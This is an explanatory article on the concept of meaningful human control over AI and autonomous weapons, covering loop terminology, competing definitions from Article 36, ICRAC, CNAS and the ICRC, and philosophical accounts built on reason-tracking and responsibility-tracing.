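# Meaningful human control over AI as ethical reasoning and the power to override

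## From a human in the loop to meaningful human control

Human control over a system is meaningful when it is good enough for its moral or legal purpose, rather than control in name only. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Writers on driverless cars, medicine and artificial intelligence in general have since adopted the phrase. There is broad agreement that people should keep some control over such systems, but much less agreement on what that requires. On a narrow reading, a person only needs to approve the system's outputs or be able to press a stop button. On a broad reading, the person must also be able and inclined to reason ethically about what the system proposes, and must have the power to override it.

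### Drawing the loop

The narrow reading draws on the older vocabulary of "the loop", roughly a cycle of decision and action. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the term to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. By 2012 Human Rights Watch was sorting weapons into three groups, and that division has lasted. Wood (2026) defines the three much as most military writers do. With a human in the loop, a person has a direct role in the system's decisions, typically by approving each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person can override it at any time. With humans off the loop (some writers say "out of"), nobody can guide or stop the system after launch.

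This distinction is hard to apply to a car with adaptive cruise control. The technology began in 1992 as a Mitsubishi system that only warned the driver of objects ahead, but later versions change the car's speed themselves by downshifting, easing the throttle or braking. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to drop the term "in the loop", points out that whether the driver is in the loop or on it depends on which process one has in mind. If the process is driving the car, including steering and choosing to switch cruise control on, the driver is in the loop. The same driver in the same car is on the loop if the process is only managing speed and following distance, because the driver is then watching a machine do the job.

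Military systems raise the same difficulty with more at stake. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside a crewed fighter, whose pilot "calls plays" for them as a coach might. One could describe that pilot as in the loop or on the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would say that a human who only gives the initial order is out of the loop.

The labels also don't indicate the quality of the human's involvement, which is a worse problem than their unclear boundaries, since plenty of useful words have those. DiNapoli writes that a label applies whether the human is awake or asleep at the switch. The US Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, shows how little the human may do. An operator certifies the target but has very little time to do so, and a former operator described the job as pressing the button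 that authorises the weapon to track and destroy. The operator appears to be in the loop, but some critics say that in such conditions they are really out of it.

The idea of a human in the loop also draws attention to whoever is at the controls rather than to the people who acted earlier. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, citing complacency and over-confidence. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The loop, as usually understood, doesn't include the people who designed that system.

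### The operator and the light bulb

One example recurs in this literature. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), take it from the philosopher Peter Asaro. A person sits in a room and, as instructed, presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon.

Hardly anyone would say that this person controls the weapon in a sense that matters, even though they are in the loop by the usual test, since the weapon does not fire unless they press the button. Article 36 (2014), a British organisation that works on weapons policy, used nearly the same case and later made it part of the basis for its position. Article 36 (2016) starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that pressing "fire"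 on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not control in any substantive sense.

Horowitz and Scharre give a good example of someone who depends on a machine but is still in control. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computer processing, may have only seconds to decide, and leaves another computer to guide the missile. They still regard the pilot as being in control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation, and judges whether this particular engagement is lawful and appropriate. The operator in the room has no information on which to base such a judgment. The two therefore differ in what they know and how they reason between the signal and the press.

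Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, extend this diagnosis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They agree that someone can be present and still lack the information or options to influence the process, or influence only the parts that matter least morally. They add that a person may act intentionally and make a real difference to the outcome but still lack meaningful control, even with more ways to intervene, because they cannot respond appropriately under the circumstances or do not appreciate what the system can actually do.

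### Where the phrase came from

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". The organisation published the paper on 23 April 2013, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held its London launch, according to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). The paper was aimed at British policy. A minister had told the House of Lords the month before that weapon systems would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note seemed to allow for less human control. It described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step that would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war.

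Article 36 argued that the minister's pledge could not settle the matter, because a human always sets some parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission. If that counts as human control, every weapon has it. Article 36 therefore used the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It listed three requirements, which did not include a power to stop the attack, but did not claim that the list was complete. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a target, the objectives and the weapon's effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

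The same paper already gave a reason for wanting a thinking human in the loop. Under the rule of proportionality, the civilian harm an attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula determines when harm is excessive. Article 36 concluded from this that someone has to make a moral judgement, and objected to the Ministry treating the rule as a hard problem for software testing.

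Wood credits Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, with coining the term "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the organisation, as do Horowitz and Scharre. Some recent papers mistakenly credit the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who themselves cite Article 36 for the principle. Their own contribution was a theory of meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human moral reasons and that its outcomes be traceable to a human who understands the system.

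The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. Governments first met to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* reports that meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions was the main common ground. UNIDIR noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so one speaker might mean control over a weapon and another control over a single strike. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the idea to self-driving cars, and Wood cites work that applies it to medicine and to AI in general. In the UN talks, the wording has shifted to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suggests this is probably because some states thought the older phrase too politicised.

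### Four early definitions

Between 2014 and 2017, four bodies tried to specify what meaningful human control requires. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2014), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, gave the Geneva meeting three minimum conditions. CNAS followed in 2015 with the paper by Horowitz and Scharre, and Article 36 set out a revised list in April 2016. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, came last with *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, its statement to the first meeting of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, dates that meeting to 13–17 November 2017.

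| Definition | What the person must know | What the person must do in thought | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2014 | Everything relevant about the target area, including changes since planning | "Active cognitive participation", with time to deliberate | A means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre (CNAS), 2015 | Enough about target, weapon and context to ensure the action is lawful | Make "informed, conscious decisions" | Not required after launch; design, testing and training provide control |
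| Article 36, 2016 | Accurate information on the aim, the technology and the context | Exercise timely judgement | A potential for timely intervention |
| ICRC, 2017 | Enough about the weapon, its surroundings and how the two interact | No separate condition | Supervision and the ability to intervene |

CNAS is the deliberate exception in the last column. Horowitz and Scharre object that commanders have lacked full, real-time awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a rock after throwing it. We cannot use a definition that rules out the sling to identify what is new about autonomy. Under such a definition, "fire and forget" missiles would also be unacceptable, though militaries use them without much controversy. Horowitz and Scharre hold that a trained operator controls such a missile by knowing its limits and how it will behave in a given environment.

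This objection to ICRAC's wording seems right, but it has less force against weapons that operate for hours. A rock is in the air for a second or two, so the thrower's picture of the scene has no time to become outdated. This is why Article 36 makes time and area central. It argues that, in environments of equal complexity, a weapon that ranges more widely or runs for longer is less predictable, and so less under control. People may walk into the area, or the commander's aim may change. Article 36's demand for intervention therefore depends on how long the system operates, and a capacity to stop it "may be necessary" over a longer period.

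Roff and Moyes (2016) set a still looser requirement in the companion paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They allow the intervention to come from another system or a process as well as from a human, and say that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. So three of the four definitions include a power to intervene, but the power differs. ICRAC wants a means of calling off the attack in every case. The ICRC pairs the ability to intervene with limits people set beforehand on the weapon's tasks, targets, operating environment, running time and movement.

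The references to the person's mind also vary. ICRAC is the most specific. It requires deliberation about the nature of the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental harm is likely, which comes close to describing moral reasoning. Horowitz and Scharre's "informed, conscious decisions" are mainly about lawfulness, although they add that relying on colleagues is no excuse for giving up moral judgement. Article 36 has "timely human judgement and action" where the summary list in Roff and Moyes has only "timely human action". This small difference fits Article 36's legal argument that humans, not machines, apply the law, attack by attack, and need some means of acting on their conclusions. The ICRC list goes no further than information and understanding, but the ICRC says in the same statement that, ethically, the right kind of control is whatever preserves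 human agency and responsibility in decisions to kill.

None of the four definitions requires the person to be willing to disagree with the machine. An officer who has the information, takes the time, and thinks the case through could satisfy all four, even if the officer then approves every recommendation because refusing one would cause trouble.

### Three words, several readings

Part of the trouble is that the phrase "meaningful human control" is open to interpretation. Article 36 was not worried by the charge that "meaningful" is vague, because any substitute, such as "appropriate" or "sufficient", would leave the same question open. It preferred "meaningful" partly because the word suggests human meaning rather than an administrative procedure. But UNIDIR warned in 2014 that the meaning of the phrase depends on how one understands each word in it. Some people think "human control" requires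 an operator who makes every critical decision, while others think good design and reliable functioning can provide it.

Robbins, whose 2023 analysis Wood cites, distinguishes three readings of "meaningful". It may describe the human, in which case software that reads X-rays needs a supervisor with medical training, not just an intelligent layperson. It may describe the control, which is how most people use it. Robbins's example is a driver who must take over from an autopilot but needs about 8 to 15 seconds to work out what is happening on the road. Or it may refer to what humans should keep control of, namely what counts as good, beautiful or worth doing.

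"Human" is no simpler. It can describe a style of control, in the way that chess commentators distinguish a human move from an engine move, and in that sense a machine could in principle exercise human control. More often it refers to the person or body in control, most obviously the operator. But designers decide whether to build the system at all, and governments decide where anyone may use it. The people the system affects have a claim too. A cyclist who catches a driver's eye at a junction has a little control over what happens next, and loses it when software is driving.

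Meaningful human control could apply to a system's outputs, but also to its training data, its inputs, the settings in which people use it, or even what counts as a good life. Robbins describes a program for detecting skin cancer whose training set included 2,436 images with a recorded skin colour, only ten of which showed darker skin. Doctors can reject the program's verdict whether or not they know this, but knowing it gives them more reason to give the verdict less weight when a patient has dark skin.

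## The broad definition and its parts

The broad conception rules out the officer who approves every recommendation to avoid trouble. On this view, a person facing an AI system's output has meaningful control over it when, and only when, five conditions hold:

1. The person has the authority to decide whether the output takes effect.
2. They have enough information about the case and the system, or can get it in the time available.
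3. They are able to reason ethically about the case, which means noticing its morally relevant features, weighing them and reaching a judgment they can defend.
4. They are inclined to do this reasoning and to act on the result, even when deferring would be easier.
5. They have an override that works, so that rejecting or changing the output changes what happens.

No published text seems to state the view in quite these words, but one can reconstruct it from several authors who each supply some of the conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It defines when human oversight is "effective", which it treats as interchangeable with "meaningful", and starts from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. The paper names four conditions that must hold for a person to reliably avert a risk: some available action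 would avert it (causal power), they can carry that action out (self-control), they know that the risk is coming and what to do about it (epistemic access), and they want to avert it (fitting intentions).

Their list overlaps with six dimensions of human control that a NATO team developed. Boardman and McNeish set out these dimensions in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the British defence ministry's research laboratory. The table compares the two lists with the broad conception.

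| Broad conception | Sterz and colleagues | Boardman and McNeish |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Causal power | Freedom of choice |
| Information and time | Epistemic access | Time to decide; understanding of the situation and the system; ability to predict the system |
| Ability to reason ethically | Sometimes part of epistemic access | Not listed |
| Inclination | Self-control and fitting intentions, in part | Not listed |
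| Working override | Causal power | Ability to change the system's behaviour |

Neither list contains the two ethical conditions in full. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer may need to know about social and moral norms, but someone can know the norms and still be unable to weigh them when they conflict. The fitting intentions they describe also differ from inclination, because an overseer may sincerely want to reduce risk and conclude that the best way to do so is to approve whatever the system proposes.

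The idea that the person must be able to reason ethically has an early source in the weapons debate. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), argues that humans should make decisions to use force because they have reason and "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to particular situations.

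How much of each condition is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues think that a factory robot might need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. The broad conception also does not require fresh deliberation before every action, since ability and inclination are standing traits. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when a worker sees that a robot is milliseconds from injuring someone and hits the stop button by reflex. The broad conception can count this as control, provided the worker can and does think about such things when there is time.

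### Three roles for the human

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), by the international lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher of science Tamburrini, is the closest published account to the broad definition that gives ethics a role of its own. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask what a human must do for control over a weapon to be "truly meaningful" rather than "perfunctory". They answer with three roles, each derived from an argument against autonomous weapons.

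The human must first be a "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing them excessive harm. Perception software can make errors that a person would easily avoid. It has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles in tests designed to fool it. A weapon might therefore do better than human soldiers on average and still make a disastrous error that a person would have caught.

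The human must also be an "accountability attractor", meaning someone whom a court could hold criminally responsible. International criminal law requires intent or knowledge, so if a weapon picks its own target and hits a hospital, the commander and the engineers may be able to say that the error was unforeseeable. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't think that making the state pay for the damage would solve this, because criminal law also declares the act wrong.

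Finally, the human must be a "moral agency enactor". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) put this more simply in an earlier paper for ICRAC: a moral agent, and not an artificial one, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The argument for this appeals to human dignity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that even in war we must acknowledge the personhood of those we deal with, and that when an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody decides whether the target should live or die. Susanne Burri disagrees. She thinks a robot that attacks an enemy combatant because of its algorithms shows no disrespect, just as a lion shows none when it hunts its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that her view reduces a decision about someone's life to a check that the target is legitimate.

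Only the role of moral agent requires ethical reasoning by its nature. An operator can stop an attack on a school bus that the software has mistaken for a military vehicle with a clear view, a rule against attacking school buses and a working switch. A person can also be criminally responsible without reasoning ethically. For example, a callous operator who fires knowing that civilians will die is an obvious candidate for prosecution. To fill the role of moral agent, however, the operator must consider whether to attack this target at all. Someone who fires whenever a light bulb goes on is a moral agent in the sense that nearly all adults are, but their moral agency has no bearing on the shot.

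The parts overlap somewhat, because the fail-safe actor must also prevent excessive harm to civilians, and deciding what is excessive takes moral judgment, as Article 36 argued.

Amoroso and Tamburrini say less about how to make sure the moral agent does any reasoning. They want weapons to give operators understandable information and explain why the system proposes a target, and training to cover the weapon's limits. These measures better inform operators, but they don't develop operators' ability to reason ethically or give them a reason to use it. So their account justifies the ethical conditions but doesn't specify what they require.

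### The drone and the kindergarten party

*Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which most of the conditions seem to hold. A drone that may be carrying a terrorist's bomb is flying towards a sports stadium. A defence system can bring it down with drones that fire nets, but the drone is over a populated area, and any bomb would probably explode on impact. An AI system tracks the drone and selects the crash site that it calculates would do least harm. A human supervisor can confirm the site, or veto it and choose another.

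In the version that goes wrong, the AI system selects a park because the data correctly show fewer people there than at the other possible sites. The supervisor, "preoccupied by the AI's recommendation" and trying to be quick, accepts the choice without checking who is in the park. The local kindergarten is holding its annual garden party there, and many children die. Christen and colleagues expect the blame to fall on the supervisor, who "could hardly have second-guessed the decision".

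The supervisor seems to have had both the authority and the means to override, since they could have vetoed the park. Nothing suggests that they were unable to reason ethically, and most adults would see at once why a kindergarten party matters. The supervisor may instead have lacked information and time, or inclination, and the description gives some support to each. If finding out who was in the park would have taken longer than the drone's remaining flight, the supervisor could not have obtained the information in time. If a camera image was one click away and the supervisor did not look because the recommendation seemed good enough, they lacked the inclination.

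The better diagnosis is probably that the supervisor lacked information and time. Christen and colleagues use the case to show how a supervisor can become a "moral scapegoat" for a machine's mistake, but someone who could easily have looked would deserve some of the blame. The diagnosis matters because a live picture of the park would help a supervisor who lacked information but would do little for one who had stopped looking. One could test which problem it was by giving the same supervisor a camera feed and another minute and seeing whether they use them.

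Even a supervisor who knew about the party would face a moral question, because moving the crash site would spare the children but probably kill more people. Christen and colleagues imagine an operator who looks and then chooses a site where more people are likely to die. Someone who gives every life equal weight would keep the park as the crash site. The broad conception requires only that somebody weigh the question, which nobody did in the version that went wrong. It doesn't determine which choice is right. An uncomfortable consequence is that putting the decision under meaningful human control could raise the death toll.

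Dividing the work differently might have helped. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default have a person select the target or choose among a program's suggestions, rather than approve the program's selection. Christen and colleagues go further and consider having the human decide first and the AI system check the decision.

### Five operators

The drone case is hard to diagnose because two conditions are in doubt at once. Cases that lack only one condition show more clearly what each contributes.

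Suppose a hospital has too few beds during a pandemic and uses an AI system to propose which patients get them. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) built a simulation of this kind, in which participants played the physician. In one of their examples, guidelines that favour younger patients over older ones, and fitter patients over less fit ones, don't settle the choice between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one. Suppose also that five doctors each review the system's proposals.

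One doctor is skilled but indifferent. She could explain that dilemma very well, but her shift ends in an hour and she approves everything. She lacks only inclination, but Sterz and colleagues consider that enough to make oversight ineffective, because an overseer who won't make the effort will not reduce any risk. Indifference need not come from bad character, and they cite work on "learned carelessness", which can develop when a system has been reliable for so long that failing to check it has had no bad consequences.

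A conscientious doctor may worry over every case, but if he sees only a score for each patient and does not know that the software ignores earlier treatment, his effort can't make up for the missing information. According to the University of York's guidance on human control, people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so.

He may not realise that he is uninformed. Christen and colleagues report an experiment in which people watched the beginnings of recorded landings in a lunar-lander game and predicted whether each would succeed. They were correct about 68% of the time when a human expert was flying, but only 58% when an AI agent was, and chance would have given 50%. They also took longer over the AI agent's landings. When asked to estimate their own accuracy, they did not notice that it was lower for the AI agent.

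The hardest case to judge from outside is the doctor who reflects but always agrees. If she has thought carefully about 300 proposals and approved them all, her record doesn't show whether she has control, because the proposals may all have been good. Her control depends on what she would have done with a bad one. If she would have rejected it, all five conditions can hold and she has as much control as a doctor who often disagrees. But her reflection may always end in a reason to go along with the system. This could happen, for example, if she must file a report after each override. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers in that position may leave an output alone if they think they could not explain rejecting it. She would then have the inclination to reason but not to act on the result.

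Van den Bosch and colleagues treat a team's compliance with guidelines as weak evidence of human control, because a system may comply by coincidence without anyone directing it. Frequent agreement is weak evidence for the same reason. The hospital would learn more by mixing in some proposals it knows are wrong.

Another doctor is willing to overrule the software, but his override doesn't work. He rejects a proposal, but the software has already assigned the bed and nothing changes. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options", and include stop buttons that don't work and workplaces that ignore the overseer's input by default. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) applies the same requirement to diagnosis. A physician who disputes the system's conclusion must have a way to change it, and the change must take effect. Authority and a working override are separate conditions because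 a doctor whose override doesn't work may still have full authority on paper.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when their choice becomes a formality. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, but a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose and could also reject all the actions, though doing nothing would not save the drone. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

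In a study by Faas and colleagues, participants who could select only one action, and so had no real choice, felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six. There was no significant difference among the other three groups. The study measured how responsible people felt, not how much control they had, and the participants were not trained overseers. Those with one option also made the best decisions, because the system had removed all the wrong options. A designer who cares only about preventing crashes would therefore have a reason to take the choice away.

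The last doctor is careful but morally mistaken. She believes that people who have smoked have a weaker claim to a bed, even when smoking makes no difference to their chances. She has thought this through and overrides the system accordingly. All five conditions appear to hold, so she has meaningful control even though she uses it badly.

Van den Bosch and colleagues distinguish a person's feeling of being in control from "normative control", which keeps the team within external guidelines, and "moral control", which makes the team act on the person's own values. The mistaken doctor has moral control, but she lacks normative control if the hospital's guidelines forbid counting smoking. In the experiment, participants felt more engaged, exercised more control and followed the guidelines better when the AI agent advised them or handled only some of the patients. They reported a lower moral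 burden when the agent handled all the patients on their instructions.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) presents an argument that a system under meaningful control must respond to reasons that really count for or against an action, not just to whatever moves the person in charge. On that argument, the mistaken doctor lacks meaningful control because the hospital's system is responding to her error.

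The five conditions are more lenient, but they set a minimum. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. This person is acting on prejudice and is not inclined to reason ethically about the applicants, so the inclination condition fails. The case of the doctor who penalises smokers is harder to judge. It depends on whether she can defend her view, and people who disagree about the ethics will probably disagree about that too.

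### How the conditions compound

Because one missing condition is enough to defeat control, small weaknesses add up quickly. The following numbers are invented, purely for illustration. Suppose the overseer has authority in 80% of cases. In 80% of those cases they also have enough information and time, in 80% of what remains they are also able to reason ethically about the case, and so on through inclination and the override. The probability that all five conditions hold is then

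0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The share of cases falls from 80% to 64%, 51%, 41% and 33% as each condition is added. An inspector who checked only for authority would conclude that the system is under control in 80% of cases, when the true figure is 33%. A perfect override would raise that figure only to 41%. For all five conditions to hold in 90% of cases, each would need a probability of about 98%, given that the earlier ones hold.

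Each probability in this calculation assumes that the earlier conditions are met, so the conditions need not be independent. The same formula would be wrong if we knew only that each condition, taken separately, held in 80% of cases. The total could then be as high as 80%, if the failures all fell in the same cases, or as low as zero, if they never overlapped. Some overlap seems likely in practice. Sterz and colleagues point out that severe time pressure can leave an overseer without enough information and also make the override useless, if the chance to press the button lasts only a split second.

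### Control or virtue?

One objection to the whole definition is that ethical reasoning and the inclination to use it are marks of a good decision-maker and have little to do with control. A getaway driver, for example, can have excellent control of a car. Whether someone could steer a system is a separate question from whether they steered it well, and conflating the two could also excuse the wrong people. Christen and colleagues note that philosophers and lawyers commonly treat control over one's actions as necessary for responsibility. If the indifferent doctor lacks control because she is indifferent, she seems to escape blame because of the same fault we would blame her for.

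Sterz and colleagues' account gives the objection some support. They summarize it as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Causal power, epistemic access and self-control (understood as what philosophers call guidance control) are together enough to make an overseer morally responsible. Fitting intentions are required only for effectiveness. So the racist in the admissions office is fully responsible for his overrides, and an objector could add that he is plainly in control of them.

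The usual reply is that power without understanding or will is only causal influence. Someone who leans on a stop button by accident halts the production line but doesn't control it. Van den Bosch and colleagues, drawing on psychology, describe control as a process of achieving goals despite disturbances, and a person can't do that without some understanding of what is happening and some interest in the outcome.

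The reply is right, but it doesn't support the ethical conditions, because the getaway driver has both understanding and will. Support for them comes from the word "meaningful", since control has to be good enough for its moral or legal purpose. If a hospital appoints a doctor to weigh the patients' claims and the doctor never does, that purpose isn't met, however well the override works. The definition also requires less than virtue, because a doctor who is careful but mistaken is still ready to think the case through and act on the conclusion, as it requires.

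The problem of blame remains, and the best answer is probably to borrow the distinction Sterz and colleagues draw. The indifferent doctor had the power, information and ability to do her job, so she is responsible for not doing it. The hospital still can't claim that its system was under meaningful human control. Both judgments can be true, but only if we give up the assumption that nobody is to blame when meaningful control is missing.

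## Systems that respond to human moral reasons

The best-known philosophical theory of meaningful human control, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, locates control in the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, whereas the broad conception locates it in the person who faces a system's output. The arrangement must respond to human moral reasons, but it need not include an operator who can step in.

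### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their theory on compatibilism, a position in the debate about free will. It holds that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, as long as they control those actions in the right way. Some other philosophers think people are responsible for their actions only if they have a special power to escape the causes acting on them. On that view, handing a decision to a machine might remove human responsibility for it altogether.

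In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used the term "guidance control" for the kind of control that moral responsibility requires. It depends on the "mechanism" behind an action, which is roughly the process by which the person decides. The mechanism must be moderately reason-responsive, meaning that in a broad enough range of circumstances, someone with a strong reason to act, or to refrain, would recognise it and act on it. A person with agoraphobia may recognise that they ought to help a stranger in the street but be unable to respond to that reason because they can't leave the house.

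The mechanism must also be the person's own. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that someone else put there. For Fischer and Ravizza, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those choices. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly relied on a random process and is still responsible for the result.

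A person can have guidance control even if they couldn't have brought about a different outcome. We ask what would have happened in other circumstances only to learn what the actual mechanism is like, much as we call a glass fragile because of what would happen if we dropped it.

The theory then counts machines as part of the mechanism, and everything else in it depends on this step. When a commander uses an autonomous weapon, the process that leads to the strike includes the commander's judgment, the weapon's sensors and software, and the interface between them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to this whole process, so that reason-responsiveness becomes "tracking" and ownership becomes "tracing".

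### Tracking and the husky in the snow

The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final. You go to make coffee, come back to see Federer serving for the match, and switch off, sure that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same two players. Federer does go on to win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know that he had won. According to Nozick, a person knows a proposition P when four conditions hold:

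1. P is true.
2. The person believes P.
3. If P were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If P were true, the person would believe it.

You fail the third condition, because you would have believed that Federer had won even if he had lost after the rain. The last two conditions are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen in other circumstances. The ordinary "if … then" of logic is too weak here, since it counts as true whenever its first part is false. Federer did win, so "if he lost, you didn't believe he won" would automatically be true.

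Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put a system in the place of the believer. The system would register children at a target if they were there, and would not if there were none. On their account, its behaviour must depend on moral reasons in the same way, so that it would behave differently if the people behind it had different moral reasons. For example, if the figures at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the system should register this, and if that changes what the humans have reason to do, its behaviour should change too.

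Their example of a failure is a program that learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It labels new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolf pictures have snow in the background and the husky pictures do not. The program responds to the snow. Varying the animal and the background separately gives these results:

| | Snow in the background | Grass in the background |
|---|---|---|
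| Wolf | "Wolf" (correct) | "Husky" (wrong) |
| Husky | "Wolf" (wrong) | "Husky" (correct) |

If the test pictures show only wolves on snow and huskies on grass, the program will look perfect. But it fails Nozick's third condition, because it would still answer "wolf" if the animal in the snow were a husky, and his fourth, because it would miss a wolf on grass. Human reasons that depend on the difference between wolves and huskies therefore can't reliably guide the program.

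The table also suggests checking for tracking by changing one thing at a time and watching the output. *CARE Drive* (2026) applies this to AI models that drive cars, testing whether their decisions respond systematically to explicitly stated human reasons. The method needs no access to a model's inner workings, but a model might respond properly in every case the testers thought of and still fail in others.

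A machine can track human moral reasons without understanding morality. Those reasons may belong to designers, lawmakers or anyone else along the chain, not just the operator. Tracking can also improve without any change to the machine. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it drives in a separate lane where it never meets any.

### Tracing and the drunk driver

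A drunk driver who causes a crash may be incapable of responsible choice at that moment. We still blame the driver, because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Their responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Responsibility for what a complex machine does may trace back to many people. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems, and pilots normally defer to them in split-second emergencies. A pilot has a duty to find out beforehand whether such a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but didn't, and whom the system then prevents from acting as they should, may be responsible for the resulting collision. But pilots also have to trust engineers and inspectors, who may be the ones at fault.

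The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, or to be in a position to understand this. The same person must also understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of those effects. To show why one person must meet both requirements, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has bad intentions, and together they have all the necessary knowledge, but tracing fails because no single person meets both requirements.

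A system can meet both conditions and still serve bad ends, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit. Their example is a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon tracks her reasons, though these are the wrong ones, and that the attack clearly traces back to her. They consider meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

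### Ranking reasons by distance

If a system should respond to human reasons, its designers need to know which ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, address this question for cars that drive themselves part of the time. John Michon's 1985 model of control, from traffic psychology, divides driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control, such as steering and braking. On this model, a person could count as controlling a car merely because it is heading where they asked, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider too weak a standard.

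They rank reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, go home, get to bed early and do well at work the next day. The intention to steer right is the most "proximal" reason, and the plans behind it are more "distal". Society's norms and values, including those behind traffic law, are more distal still. Distal reasons are usually more complex, and they affect the car only through more proximal ones.

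On this scale, only the order of the reasons matters. A Mars rover would respond to an Earth-based operator's steering intentions about 14 minutes late, but those intentions would still be the most proximal. The scale also helps identify who has influence, since drivers typically supply the proximal reasons and governments some of the distal ones. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) adds detail with thirteen categories of reasons at moral, strategic, tactical and operational levels.

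A car that responds to all its driver's commands may still not be under meaningful human control. In 2016 a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and hit it, killing the Tesla's driver. The car responded to his proximal reasons, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that nobody had designed the car to respond to that aim when its sensors failed and he wasn't ready to take over. It could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings.

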